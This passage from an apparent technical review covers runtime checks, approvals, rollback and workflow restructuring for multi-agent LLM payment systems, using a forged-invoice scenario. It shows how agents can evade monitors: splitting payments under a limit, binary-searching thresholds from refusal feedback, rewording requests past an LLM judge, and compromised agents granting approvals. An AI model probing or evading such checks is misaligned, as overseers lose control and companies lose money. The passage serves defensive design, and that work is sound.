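If P proposes three payments of 2,000 euros and then stops, the automaton releases two payments, drops the third, inserts a report and lets the run end. The automaton is sound because no row releases a payment above the limit or ends the run with a report missing. It is transparent because it leaves a run of "pay 2,000, report, stop" unchanged. A monitor that could only halt would also prevent the third payment, but it would end the run before O received a report of the first two.

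The rule about reports isn't a safety property, since a run with an unreported payment becomes acceptable once the report goes out. The automaton can enforce it only because the host always sends "stop". Bauer and colleagues proved that if a program can produce any sequence of actions and end anywhere, even an edit automaton can precisely enforce only safety properties. P's model is much like such a program, so the host has to provide any guarantee beyond safety properties. Bauer and colleagues suggest adding a stop event before the program exits and treating a timeout as a stop event too.

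Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) later showed that some monitors can enforce more than safety properties, contrary to what many security researchers believed. An edit automaton, for instance, can hold actions back until the run is valid again. In an example by Bauer and colleagues, a shopper who takes n apples must pay for n, and the automaton releases neither action until the shopper has attempted both.

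Holding actions back works less well for agents. While the monitor holds a payment call, the bank can't answer it, so P can't report whether the payment succeeded. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), which applies this theory to agents that use tools, cites mandatory-results automata, a later model that covers both actions and their results.

Soundness and transparency also don't specify what should happen to a bad run. Bielova and Massacci (2008), in *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, tried "as an exercise" to derive the apple automaton from its designers' theorem and failed. The published automaton and one built from the theorem behaved the same on valid runs but differently on invalid ones. In one invalid run, a shopper took an apple without paying, browsed, and then paid for two apples and took them. The published automaton issued a warning and let the later purchase through,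 while the other let nothing through.

The same freedom applies to payments. A monitor that reduced P's third payment from 2,000 to 1,000 euros would be just as sound and transparent as one that dropped it, so the company can't use the theory to choose between them.

### Changing a handover, and telling the sender

Under Tallam's modify verdict, the agent receives the changed version as if it were the original, so it doesn't learn of the change. For ordinary programs, Bauer and colleagues recommend instead that the monitor signal each suppression or insertion so that the program can recover. For agents, whether the monitor should tell the agent depends on the change.

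**Narrowing the scope.** O gives P the power to pay and to edit the supplier register, and the check removes the power to edit. This is the least risky change to make silently, because P can do less harm with less authority. But unless O is told, it will keep planning as if P could edit the register, and when an edit fails, it may assume P is faulty and assign the task again. P's host also needs to know the new scope so that P's model doesn't waste attempts on edits.

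**Removing an attached document.** O attaches a supplier contract and writes "apply the discount in the attached contract". The check removes the contract because P isn't cleared to read it. If the brief doesn't show that something was removed, P's model may invent a discount, much as the orchestrators in *Lost in Delegation* added wrong details. A marker in place of the document would show P that something is missing, and notifying O would let it send just the percentage. If the brief is going to B, outside the company, even a marker reveals that the contract exists, so the company could notify only the sender, which can then reword the brief.

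A check can allow a request but lower an amount in it. Suppose P has 1,000 euros left and wants to pay an invoice for 2,000, so the check lowers the payment to 1,000. If P isn't told, it reports the invoice as settled while the supplier is still owed half. O's records then disagree with the bank's, and nobody has a reason to compare them until the supplier complains. Even if P is told, a refusal is probably better, because few people who say "settle this invoice" want half of it settled. Lowering a number causes less trouble when a partial result is still useful, such as a search that returns fewer records.

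**The check can replace the recipient.** For example, P addresses a transfer to B, but the check sends it to a payment agent inside the company. In the terms above, this is a transformation, since another party now has the work. If P doesn't know about the change and the user cancels at 17:00, P will send the cancellation to B, which never received the transfer. The company's record of who acted for whom will also be wrong if it still names B.

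A check could also replace the forged account number with the one in the supplier register. The thief then gets nothing, but if the check doesn't report the change, nobody learns that someone is sending forged invoices. If the whole invoice was made up, the company has also paid a real supplier money it didn't owe.

Changing a request without telling the sender is safest when the change doesn't affect what the sender is trying to do. In Tallam's example of the modify verdict, the check replaces a sensitive identifier with a token, which the tool and the agent then use in its place. This resembles effective enforcement, where a monitor may substitute an equivalent action, although Ligatti and colleagues require equivalence only for runs that were already valid. Whether or not the sender is notified, the company's log should keep both the original and modified requests so that an investigator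 can tell which one introduced an error.

### When the order of changes matters

Schneider showed that monitors that can only halt enforce all their policies when used together. A company can therefore add another such monitor without weakening the ones it has, but this is no longer true once a monitor can change a request.

Suppose R sends its invoice list to O, and two rules apply. A privacy rule replaces account numbers with "[REDACTED]", since O doesn't need them. A fraud rule checks each account number against the supplier register and denies the message if any doesn't match.

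| Order of the rules | Honest invoice | Forged invoice |
|---|---|---|
| compare, then redact | passes, redacted | refused |
| redact, then compare, ignoring missing numbers | passes, redacted | passes, redacted |
| redact, then compare, refusing missing numbers | refused | refused |

The fraud check works as the company wants only if it runs before the redaction. In Strands Agents, handlers run in the order the developer registered them, and later handlers see the changed content. A developer who puts a new redaction handler at the top of the list can therefore disable the fraud check without touching its code. Giving refusals priority over changes doesn't help, because the fraud rule no longer finds anything to refuse.

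Checking the original request against every refusal rule before changing it would solve this case, but a later change can also introduce a violation that wasn't in the original. Bauer and colleagues warn that when two edit automata run in sequence, the second may insert actions that the first would have forbidden.

For example, one monitor might drop all emails to outsiders, while another adds a confirmation email to the supplier after each payment. If the email filter runs first, the confirmation goes out and breaks the filter's rule. If the filter runs last, the supplier gets no confirmation, which breaks the other rule. Neither order satisfies both policies, so a combined monitor would have to refuse the payment. Bauer and colleagues note that automata can safely run one after another if they deal with entirely different actions.

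Each rule therefore needs to specify which version of a request it applies to. The account comparison needs the original, and the ban on outside emails needs the final version. If checking the final version leads to another change, the system has to check again, so it also needs a limit on rounds of checking.

Some changes give the same result in any order. For example, two spending caps a and b can be applied in either order, because min(min(x, a), b) = min(min(x, b), a) for any amount x. The same is true of two restrictions that each remove fixed permissions from a scope. A company that mostly uses such changes has fewer orderings to consider.

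### Conflicts between policies

Policies can also conflict by returning different verdicts on the same request. Strands Agents ranks verdicts in a fixed order: deny, confirm, guide, transform and proceed. If several handlers return guide, the framework combines all their advice into one message without reconciling it, so the model could receive instructions both to include the account number and to leave it out.

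FORGE similarly lets any denial override any permission. Microsoft's published example for ACS runs a single policy just before a tool call, and that policy returns one verdict. In a setup like that, whoever writes the policy has to resolve any conflicts within it.

In Tallam's procedure, the engine first refuses the action if any principal in the delegation chain lacks the necessary permission. If the permission exists but one of its conditions fails, such as a spending limit, the engine chooses between modify, narrow, pause and escalate "according to policy". Tallam does not rank these four. The procedure is meant to return the same verdict for the same inputs, but it does so only if the policy's author has ranked them.

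Giving refusal priority over change is cautious, but it sometimes blocks a brief unnecessarily. One rule might refuse any brief with a payroll file attached, while another removes payroll files. If both examine the original brief, it is refused, even though removing the file would have solved the problem. If the removal comes first, as Strands Agents would allow, the brief goes through. The company would probably want that order for the payroll file, but it needs the comparison first for the account numbers, so no single order suits every pair of policies.

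### Denial as feedback to the agent

A refusal can include a reason. In Strands Agents, the model receives the reason for a denial and can change its approach. This may make agents much more useful, since an agent in the VeriGuard experiments completed far more tasks when the system prompted it for a new plan than when the system only blocked the action.

Several systems return more than a reason. *MENTOR* (2026) blocks an unsafe call and names either a call that has to come first or corrected arguments. If P tried to pay before looking up the supplier, it might advise querying the register. *MENTOR* can also act while the model is still writing a call, by ruling out pieces of text that would form an unsafe one. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that asks the model again for a compliant call. After a set number of failures, it returns an error that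 informs the agent's later steps. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) describes TRIAD, which adds "update" to the usual choice between proceeding and refusing, with feedback that helps the agent revise its plan.

Checks can raise the share of completed tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports such a gain from small programs that check a call's arguments against a database. The programs prevented silent data errors that would have made the task impossible to finish. This gain depends on the benchmark, which scored the final state of the data. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, cautions that blocking unsafe actions doesn't by itself ensure that the agent completes its task safely.

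The same feedback can help an agent find the limits of the policy. If P learns that "payments over 1,000 euros need approval", it can split a payment of 1,900 euros into two of 950. A model might do this just to finish its task, without any attacker involved. Withholding the reason only slows the search. An agent that knows the limit is below 8,192 euros can find it to the nearest euro with 13 yes-or-no answers, by halving the range each time. With payments, every attempt below the limit costs money, but probing a message filter may cost nothing.

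Repeated attempts are a particular problem when a language model acts as judge. If each rewording of a request had an independent 17% chance of getting past Anthropic's judge, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 61% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and feedback might raise the chance further by showing the agent what to reword. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much an attacker gains from refusals.

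Rules that compare a request with an independent record are harder to get around. Even if P learns exactly how the account check works, the forged number still won't match the register. A limit on the total also stops the split payment, whether or not P knows the limit. Where the company relies on a judge or a threshold, it can count refusals across the whole session and stop the task or escalate after a few. Strands Agents doesn't limit how many times a guide verdict can make the model try again. According to its documentation, developers should count the attempts themselves and switch to a denial.

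The wording of the feedback also matters, and in the MALADE test it made the approval a formality. Corrected arguments can disclose data too. If a refusal includes the registered account number, whoever controls P receives it. A refusal such as "The account does not match the register, refer this to O" gives P a useful next step without revealing the number, which the company can keep in its log.

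## Restructuring the workflow instead of refusing a step

Refusing P's payment to the forged account stops that payment, but O still relies on R's list, and P can still both edit the supplier register and make payments. Sometimes it is better to change which agent does what, or in which order. A policy can require such a change only if the software represents the workflow explicitly, usually as a graph in which each node is a subtask assigned to an agent and each arrow shows where a result goes next.

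### Five changes to the invoice run

The graphs below add three agents. V compares accounts with the supplier register, R2 is a second invoice reader, and S maintains the register.

```
original:         read (R) -> brief (O) -> pay (P) -> transfer (B)

insert a review:  read (R) -> brief (O) -> compare (V) -> pay (P) -> transfer (B)

reassign:         read (R2) -> brief (O) -> pay (P) -> transfer (B)

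split, before:    edit register and pay (P)
split, after:     edit register (S) -> pay (P)

cut a link:       read (R)     brief (O) -> pay (P) -> transfer (B)

go back:          pay (P) fails a check, so the run resumes before brief (O)
```

A review helps only if its result binds the next agent. V might write "do not pay until the supplier confirms the account", but P's model might treat that as advice. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) reports that agents in such handovers repeatedly weakened constraints that an earlier agent had identified correctly. V's host should therefore also send the finding to P's enforcement point, which can hold the payment however P's model interprets the text.

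Replacing R with R2 makes sense if the problem is in R itself, such as an attacker's instruction in its memory. It achieves little if R2 runs on the same model and opens the same forged invoice. R2 also needs access to the mailbox, and someone who has that access must delegate it to R2.

Splitting a task so that no agent holds two sensitive permissions is an old accounting control called separation of duty. After the split, P can pay but can't change the account it pays to, though it could still ask S to change it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) warns that separation becomes self-approval when agents can approve one another. S therefore needs evidence that P didn't supply, such as a confirmation from the supplier's known phone number.

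The approval also has to be specific. In one pattern from *L3M* (2026), a design for agents that extend their own software, no agent both writes and runs a program, and the approval names the program's exact bytes. An approval in the invoice run could likewise name each supplier, account and amount, so P can't alter the list afterwards.

Cutting the link from R to O keeps the forged number away from O but also leaves O without any invoices. A company can find out beforehand which links matter most. *MESA* (2026) runs a workflow normally, then repeats it once per link, replacing the messages on that link with plausible but false information and letting all later agents respond as usual. The links whose corruption does the most damage are the ones to guard first, and possibly the ones to cut in an emergency.

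### Changing the plan before it runs

A plan is easiest to change before any step has run. Suppose O plans to read the mailbox, update the register and pay. When O forms this plan, Tallam's engine would evaluate the steps' accumulated side effects and the chain's authority for all of them. It could then use the modify verdict to add V's comparison to the plan. That verdict takes a rewriting function as an input, so somebody has to write the rule that turns a bad plan into a better one.

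This part of the architecture has not been tested with live agents. Tallam measured the core of the policy engine, which reached decisions in a few microseconds, and left evaluation of the full system to others.

CUGA FLO, which IBM researchers presented in June, can change a workflow while it runs. Fournier and Limonad (2026), in *A Process Harness for Uplifting Legacy Workflows to Agentic BPM*, describe it as a layer around a conventional workflow engine. The engine holds the graph and executes it. A developer can attach a hook to any arrow, together with a policy in ordinary language. When the run reaches that arrow, the engine pauses and sends a language model the policy, the history and the remaining tasks. The model returns one of seven actions:

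| Action | Effect on the workflow | Possible use in the invoice run |
|---|---|---|
| CONTINUE | none | P pays |
| SKIP_NODE | skips the next step | omit a reminder to a supplier who has already replied |
| SKIP_TO | jumps to any remaining step | go straight to reporting a suspicious invoice |
| SWAP_NODES | exchanges two steps | compare accounts before writing the brief |
| TERMINATE | ends the run | stop after finding a forged invoice |
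| REMOVE_NODE | takes a step out of the graph | drop the register update |
| ADD_NODE | puts a new step into the graph | add V's comparison |

None of the seven assigns a task to a different agent or undoes a completed step, and the engine can add or remove only steps that haven't run yet.

CUGA FLO also applies policies where the workflow branches. Ordinary code first evaluates the branching condition, and a model then uses the result and a written policy to choose the branch. In the one worked example, a loan application, a credit score above 0.6 leads to approval, but the policy raises the threshold to 0.75 for loans over 50,000. An applicant with a score of 0.82 passes. A hook on the approval path then applies a different policy that subjects this applicant to a regulatory restriction, and the model skips to the rejection step.

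A filter outside the model limits what the hooks can do. Each process has a list of permitted action types, and if the model selects one that isn't on the list, the software substitutes a default. Fournier and Limonad call this a safe default and give CONTINUE as an example, but continuing could be the most dangerous choice for a payment. If the model selects termination because of a forged account, and the list doesn't permit it, the software defaults to CONTINUE and P pays the forger. The filter also checks only the type of action, so a process that permits skipping to the rejection step also permits skipping past V's comparison.

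The loan example shows that the parts work together, but Fournier and Limonad report no benchmark or attack. The hook's rule only compares an applicant's number with a restricted one, which an ordinary program could do more reliably. Fournier and Limonad acknowledge that CUGA FLO can't ensure that a model's reasoning follows its policy.

### Cutting off a compromised agent

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests cutting links in groups of agents that discuss a question over several rounds while some members spread false information. After each round, a neural network trained on labelled conversations uses the agents' messages and links to estimate which agents are compromised. The software then removes those agents' outgoing links for the next round.

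In one test, a chain of agents running on GPT-4o-mini answered common-sense questions. The share of agents with wrong or malicious answers rose from 29.1% at the start to 45.9% after three rounds. With G-Safeguard it was 27.5% after three rounds, so cutting the links stopped the spread but left most of the initial errors in place. For attacks that tried to make agents misuse tools, G-Safeguard reduced the share after three rounds from 36.5% to 3.0%. On school mathematics with GPT-4o, it made a difference of less than one percentage point because false answers hardly spread even without it.

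*BlindGuard* (2025) cuts the links in both directions and doesn't need labelled examples of attacks. *INFA-Guard* (2026) keeps the group's structure. It replaces a suspected attacker with a copy of a trustworthy agent and has a language model clean up the replies of agents the attacker has misled. The paper compares it with G-Safeguard in randomly connected groups running on GPT-4o-mini. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of agents misled after three rounds, and the second is the share of tasks in which the majority answered correctly or resisted the attack.

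| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| false answers to common-sense questions | 59.3% / 41.7% | 31.7% / 68.3% | 23.3% / 76.7% |
| misuse of tools | 67.5% / 33.3% | 13.1% / 88.7% | 2.1% / 98.3% |
| false records in an agent's memory | 38.3% / 63.3% | 18.0% / 83.3% | 6.1% / 96.7% |

Replacement worked better than cutting here, though INFA-Guard wasn't the best defence in every test. With the model Qwen3-235B, attackers misled 0.3% of agents into misusing tools under another defence, AgentSafe, compared with 3.7% under INFA-Guard.

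Isolating an agent as soon as it looks suspicious can disrupt harmless work when the detector is wrong. *DynaTrust* (2026) tested this on groups of coding agents, some of which behaved normally until a trigger made them malicious. Immediate isolation blocked 94.8% of attacks, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 85.4% to 66.5%, and the system flagged 15.3% of harmless samples as malicious. DynaTrust instead raises or lowers an agent's trust score as evidence accumulates, and replaces the agent once the score falls below a threshold. This method blocked 92.4% of attacks, the group completed 84.9% of tasks, and the false alarm rate was 2.2%.

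A gradual response works better for code that somebody can still review than for payments. In a case study of 100 turns, DynaTrust's score dropped after an attack on turn 7, but the malicious agent stayed in the group until turn 69. A malicious agent with access to a bank account needs only one successful attack to do harm. The method also assumes that most agents that vote on a suspicious message are honest.

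These results may not carry over to the invoice run. Most of the groups had several agents working on the same question, so they could lose one and still answer, but R is O's only source of invoices. INFA-Guard also needs to observe at least one round of conversation before it can identify an attacker, while R sends its list once and P pays soon afterwards. Cutting R's links also leaves its mailbox access in place, and withdrawing that access takes a separate step.

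### Going back to a checkpoint

Suppose P pays 1,900 euros to the forged account at 15:30, and V discovers the mismatch ten minutes later. Tallam's rollback verdict would return the agents to a checkpoint from before the payment and run a compensating action for each outside effect since then. Restoring the checkpoint resets the agents' state, but the bank still has a record of the transfer.

The idea of compensating actions comes from database research, where a saga is a long transaction that consists of smaller ones, each with an operation that can reverse its effects. If a later step fails, the system runs these operations in reverse order. For the invoice, they could be:

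| Step | Compensating action | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| S enters the new account in the register | restore the old account | nothing, if no one has used the entry |
| P pays | ask for the money back | a loss, if the recipient refuses |
| P emails a confirmation | send a correction | the supplier has read both emails |

Tallam therefore classifies actions in advance as compensable, partly compensable or non-compensable, and requires explicit authorisation for non-compensable actions, such as executed payments. It helps to place the payment as late as possible in the plan, because the steps before it are easier to reverse.

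Even restoring the register entry can undo another agent's work when agents work at the same time. If another agent has corrected the supplier's address since the checkpoint, restoring the whole old entry erases that correction. Tallam proposes detecting such conflicts but doesn't specify how.

Restoring an earlier state can also make matters worse. In the opening example of *ACRFence* (2026), an agent sends a bank transfer, and the framework then restores a checkpoint from before it. When the agent retries, its model writes a new payment reference, so the bank accepts it as a new transaction and pays twice. A conventional program would probably have reused the original reference, which would let the bank recognise the duplicate. *ACRFence* surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that ensured each tool call took effect exactly once.

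Their remedy is a log of irreversible effects that survives the restoration. When the agent resumes, the software checks the log and either replays the recorded effect or treats what follows as a new branch. A simpler protection for P would be to have the host, not the model, assign each payment's reference and store it outside the checkpoint.

The same applies to anything that limits authority. If the checkpoint includes the sum P has already paid, restoring it resets the sum to zero, and P can spend the 5,000 euros again. A one-time approval that P has used can become valid again in the same way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls this "authority resurrection" and lists it among the known attacks on restored checkpoints.

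*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. It calls SagaLLM, which applies sagas to language-model agents, the most principled approach to handling external effects. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM relies on prompts for some operations, so a model's error can spoil the compensation. The objection is serious for payments because compensation often runs just after the same model has made a mistake.

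### Whether anyone can still do the remaining steps

Every change to a workflow can leave a later step that nobody is allowed to perform. Researchers in access control call the question of whether this has happened the workflow satisfiability problem. They developed it for employees in business processes, and *The Authorization Policy Existence Problem* (2016) defines it compactly. Given a set of steps S, a set of users U, a list A of who may perform which step, and a set of constraints C, is there a plan

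π: S → U

that gives every step an authorised user and satisfies every constraint? For agents, U contains the agents and any people who can take a step.

Suppose the company requires three different agents to prepare, approve and pay an invoice. R or P may prepare it, O or P may approve it, and only P may pay. That leaves four assignments to consider:

| Prepare | Approve | Pay | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
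| R | O | P | yes |
| R | P | P | no, P approves and pays |
| P | O | P | no, P prepares and pays |
| P | P | P | no, P does everything |

Now suppose R has prepared the invoice, O is busy, and P asks to approve it. A check on this request alone would allow it, since P may approve invoices and didn't prepare this one. But P is the only agent with permission to pay, and once it approves the invoice, the rule bars it from paying. The invoice is then stuck even though nobody has broken a rule, and somebody may be tempted to suspend the rule to get it paid.

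The decision point can avoid this by checking, before it accepts an assignment, whether the remaining steps could still be validly assigned, given the steps already taken and the proposed one. Here they could not, so it refuses P as approver and waits for O.

It should run the same search before it restructures anything. If it cuts off O, no valid plan remains. If it adds a comparison that a fourth agent, V, must perform, the plan works only if the company has V.

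### How hard the search is

There are up to nᵏ ways to assign n agents to k steps. Three agents and three steps give at most 27 assignments, but ten agents and 20 steps give up to 10²⁰, far too many to try while P waits for a verdict.

No known method solves the workflow satisfiability problem quickly in every case. *Algorithms for the workflow satisfiability problem engineered for counting constraints* (2015) notes that the problem is NP-hard even if the only constraints require different users for certain pairs of steps. This is because it then includes the hard problem of colouring a map so that no two neighbours match. The steps are the countries, the agents are the colours, and steps that need different agents share a border.

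The problem is much easier to solve when there are few steps. If the constraints only require different agents for some steps and the same agent for others, the problem is fixed-parameter tractable, meaning that the running time may grow very quickly with the number of steps but only moderately with the number of agents.

When all the constraints in a workflow of k steps require different agents, the company can leave any step with at least k authorised agents until last, because the other k − 1 steps use at most k − 1 of them. Each remaining step has at most k − 1 candidates, so there are at most (k − 1)ᵏ combinations to try, however many agents the company has. Five steps give at most 1,024 combinations. Ten steps give up to about 3.5 billion, so the company would need a better algorithm than trying them all.

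With arbitrary constraints, even a small number of steps probably doesn't guarantee a fast answer. *Iterative Plan Construction for the Workflow Satisfiability Problem* (2013) cites a proof that the general problem is W[1]-hard, which makes a fixed-parameter algorithm highly unlikely. This gives policy authors a reason to use only types of constraint with known efficient algorithms. *On the Workflow Satisfiability Problem with Class-Independent Constraints* (Crampton, Gagarin and colleagues, 2015) extended those types to include rules about groups of users, such as departments. A company could use such a rule to require that the preparing and approving agents run on different models. Crampton and colleagues consider efficiency particularly important for monitors that make decisions while the workflow is running.

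These results assume that there are fewer tasks than users, which *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems* (2017) describes as typical of business processes. That assumption may not fit agents, because an orchestrator might split a job into 50 subtasks for five agents. However, steps without constraints drop out of the search because any authorised agent can do them, so k is only the number of steps that a separation rule covers. In a payment process, that may be three or four. Nobody seems to have published a test of such a search in a running system of language-model agents.

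The search also counts O and R as separate parties even if they run on the same model and are likely to make the same mistake.

### Restructuring that never ends

A changed plan goes through the same checks as the original and may fail again. The engine might replace R with R2 because R passed on a forged account, then replace R2 because it read the same invoice and passed on the same account, and then bring back R. Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar oscillation, in which a task moves back and forth between marginally qualified agents, and a cascade, in which one failure triggers many reassignments. They suggest, but have not tested, waiting periods before an agent can bid for a task again, smaller updates to agents' reputations, and fees that rise with frequent reassignment.

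A stricter rule lets the engine remove an agent from a step's list of candidates but never put it back during the same run, so the engine eventually runs out of changes. The three-step example has five pairs of step and permitted agent, so the engine can remove at most five. Added steps need a separate limit, or the engine could keep inserting reviews. The rule's drawback is that a false alarm excludes a good agent for the rest of the run.

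Once the limit is reached, the response should depend on whether the task is reversible. Tomašev and colleagues would reassign a reversible subtask automatically, so R's reading could go to another agent several times. A payment that fails its check would stop at once.

### Who answers for a rewritten plan

Suppose the engine replaces P with another payment agent, which pays the wrong supplier. Responsibility is hard to assign because the user never chose that agent, O planned to use P, and the engine applied a rule that an administrator wrote months earlier.

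The technical designs supply records that help settle the matter. CUGA FLO logs every intervention and the policy behind it. But Fournier and Limonad also let the company change a policy during a run, with immediate effect, so the log must include the exact version of the text that the model read. The log should also keep the plan from before the change, as with a modified request.

A log doesn't establish who is responsible, though. A reasonable default is that the policy engine's operator is responsible for the changes the engine makes, since the user and O couldn't prevent them, while O remains responsible for the parts of its plan that the engine left unchanged. That division works only if O receives the new plan and can object to it, and if the engine can't assign a task that goes beyond the user's grant. Someone must also be responsible for compensating actions. In Tallam's architecture,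 a rule that authorises an action under some condition also authorises its reversal if the condition later fails, so the company that wrote the rule would be responsible for asking a supplier to return a payment.

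## Passing a decision up to a person or a more authorised agent

P proposes to pay 1,900 euros to a supplier that the company added to its register this morning. The account matches the register, the amount is within the limit and it is 15:30, so none of the rules described so far stops the payment. But the request would look the same if a fraudster had got a false supplier into the register. The software can't tell whether the supplier is real, so the check returns "escalate" and someone else has to decide.

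### One escalation from trigger to resumption

A fixed rule can trigger escalation. *AESP* (Wang, 2026), a protocol for agents that spend money, has eight checks, including a review of first payments, and sends anything that fails a check to the owner. Repeated refusals can also trigger escalation. Anthropic's auto mode stops the agent and asks the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If there is no user to ask, it ends the run.

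P's host now has to hold the call until it gets a decision. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a firewall for tool calls that pauses the agent, so it calls no tools or model while the software checks every two seconds, for up to five minutes, whether a reviewer has answered. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design that lets the agent do other work while it waits. The software saves the tool name and arguments, gives the agent an identifier for the pending request, and runs the saved call after approval, so the model can't change the arguments in the meantime. P could then pay other invoices, although those payments draw on the same 5,000 euros.

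The host sends the request to an approver, in this case someone in the finance department who can phone the supplier. In AEGIS, the reviewer sees the tool's name, its full arguments and any risk signals. The finance approver also needs to know who registered the supplier and when. The call doesn't include this, so the host has to add it from the register.

Finance can approve or refuse, and a refusal should include a reason that P can pass on. If nobody answers within the time limit, the host should treat the request as refused. A five-minute limit may be enough for a developer at a screen but not for a phone call to a supplier. Two hours would be more realistic here, and would still end before the user's grant expires at 18:00.

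If finance approves at 16:10, the host should rerun the other checks before it releases the payment. Finance has only confirmed that the supplier is genuine, and P may have spent most of the 5,000 euros since 15:30.

### What an approval must be bound to

According to Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval itself and the approval covers exactly the action that runs. They take the second condition from European payment rules, which require the code a payer enters to be linked to the amount and the payee, so that changing either invalidates the code.

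For P's payment, the approval could look like this, with invented values:

```
action:          transfer
amount_eur:      1900
payee:           supplier 4417
account:         (full number)
reference:       invoice 2203
register_entry:  version 1, created today at 09:12
requested_by:    user -> O -> P
approved_by:     finance (signed)
policy:          version 12
expires:         17:30
uses:            1
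```

Without the account number, P could obtain approval for one account and pay another. The register entry matters because someone could change what the name "supplier 4417" refers to. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026), a design for coding agents, handles this problem by binding each approval to the requesting agent's sandbox, the tool, the exact parameters and the file that a file name refers to. If another file replaces that one, the approval no longer matches. Each approval also expires after ten minutes.

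The chain prevents another agent from using finance's approval. The policy version matters if, for example, version 13 requires two approvers for new suppliers.

Limiting an approval to one use is harder than it sounds. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, sending the call uses up the approval even if the tool then fails. P would have to ask again after a lost connection, which is inconvenient but safer, because the first transfer may have reached the bank. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) points out that software can also issue a new token for a confirmation that an agent has already used, so the system has to count uses of the confirmation itself.

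Existing products often don't bind an approval to the specific action approved. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten systems that run agents and could test this binding in eight. In four of those, the action could still change after approval. By their reading, none of the ten produces an approval record that an outsider could verify.

### Approving a summary

Suppose P asks finance to approve a "routine payment to a registered supplier". That description is accurate, but it omits that the supplier was registered only a few hours ago. If finance approves the payment based on this description, nobody has judged the risky part.

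Bhadane and colleagues give an example from insurance. A program finds three exceptions to the underwriting guidelines in an application, and an agent condenses them into "one material issue" and recommends accepting it. A junior underwriter relies on this summary and approves the application. The approval is faulty because the summary contradicted the facts and the underwriter lacked the authority to approve a risk of that size. Their system stores the three exceptions as facts and the summary as a separate claim, so it can detect the contradiction.

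Kodathala and colleagues tested how the description of an action affects whether language models approve it. In one case, an agent had to email a report to the user's boss and secretly copied in an outside address. All 15 models approved the email when they read the agent's own description, but refused it when trusted software had built the description from the actual call. Across all attacks, the share that the models caught rose from 30% to 98%. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a placeholder in the test material. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show how often a person would notice the attacks.

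The improvement also depends on the attack being visible in the call. A payment to a false supplier looks the same as a payment to a real one, even if the software displays it accurately.

### Approvals that lapse when the facts change

The runtime that Bhadane and colleagues describe distinguishes an approval, which is a recorded decision by a person or an authorised agent, from an allowance, which is the runtime's current permission to act. It responds to a proposed action with allow, hold, escalate or deny. A held action must wait, for instance because evidence is missing or it is unclear which version of a policy applies. Deny is for actions that the rules forbid to everyone, so escalating them wouldn't help.

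In the invoice run, the mechanism would work like this:

1. Finance approves the payment at 16:10. The runtime records every fact and rule that its decision depends on, including the amount, the register entry, finance's authority and the policy version. Bhadane and colleagues call this the decision read set.
2. The other requirements are met, so the runtime issues an allowance.
3. At 16:14, S corrects the supplier's account number in the register. The change enters the runtime's log and affects something in the read set, so the allowance becomes invalid.
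4. Just before the transfer, the connector that holds the payment login asks whether the allowance is still current. It isn't, so the connector holds the payment and the runtime decides again.

If S restores the old number, the old allowance stays invalid. A change to a different supplier's entry has no effect on it.

In their 42-case replay, Bhadane and colleagues compared the runtime with a system that checks an action once and never looks again.

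| | Checked once | State-bound runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals that later became invalid and were detected | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Actions that took effect although the final facts ruled them out | 15 of 23 | 1 of 23 |
| Proposed actions sent to a person | 5 of 43 | 14 of 43 |

The remaining bad effect came from an action that was valid when it left the runtime, but the facts changed afterwards. The comparison strongly favours the runtime because the other system was designed not to re-evaluate anything. Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge that a policy engine that checks again just before execution could catch many of the same changes. The runtime's particular advantage is that it records which approval an action relies on and what that approval was based on. The runtime also sent people nearly three times as many requests as the other system.

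The number would be higher if every change invalidated every allowance. In five further cases with many irrelevant events, a version that worked this way had to decide again 74 times, while the selective version never did. But the selective version is safe only if the read set is complete. If finance confirmed the supplier by phone and nobody listed the phone number as a dependency, the allowance would stay valid even after the number was found to be false.

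### Who decides for an agent three hops down

B is three hops from the user. Suppose B's software detects that the new supplier's account was opened last week, and B requests a decision on whether to go ahead. Four parties could answer that request.

| Approver | Reason to ask | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| P, the parent | knows the payment and answers in seconds | requested the payment itself |
| O, the orchestrator | has the user's request and the overall plan | relied on the same invoice list as P |
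| the user | gave the original authority | may know nothing about the supplier, or be away |
| finance, which is responsible for the account and the register | can verify the supplier | may not know why the user wants the payment |

The choice should depend on what B is asking. Nobody can approve more than their own authority covers, so O can't raise the 5,000 euro limit, but the user might be able to. Finance should answer whether the supplier is real. Some payments raise both questions. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) offers a way to require both answers by defining a group delegation that is valid only if a set number of principals approve it.

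A question can lose detail as it passes up a chain of agents, just as a request can on its way down. If B asks P, P asks O, and O asks the user, "this account was opened last week" may reach the user as "the bank needs confirmation". B's host should therefore send the original question to the company's decision point, which can choose the approver and forward the question unchanged.

### How a compromised parent can approve what it should not

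P is the easiest party for B to ask, but also the most likely to have been misled. If a forged invoice contains a claim that finance has approved the payment, and that claim has reached P's model through R's list and O's brief, P may well answer B's question with "yes, finance has approved this". B then sends the money on its client's confirmation, and the escalation has made matters worse because the log now contains an approval.

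Agents have made similar mistakes in tests. Kodathala and colleagues recount two cases from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study in which researchers attacked working agents. In the first, someone other than the agent's owner requested a destructive reset. The agent asked twice for confirmation, and the same person confirmed both times. In the second, two agents rightly distrusted an email but checked with the owner through an account that might have been compromised.

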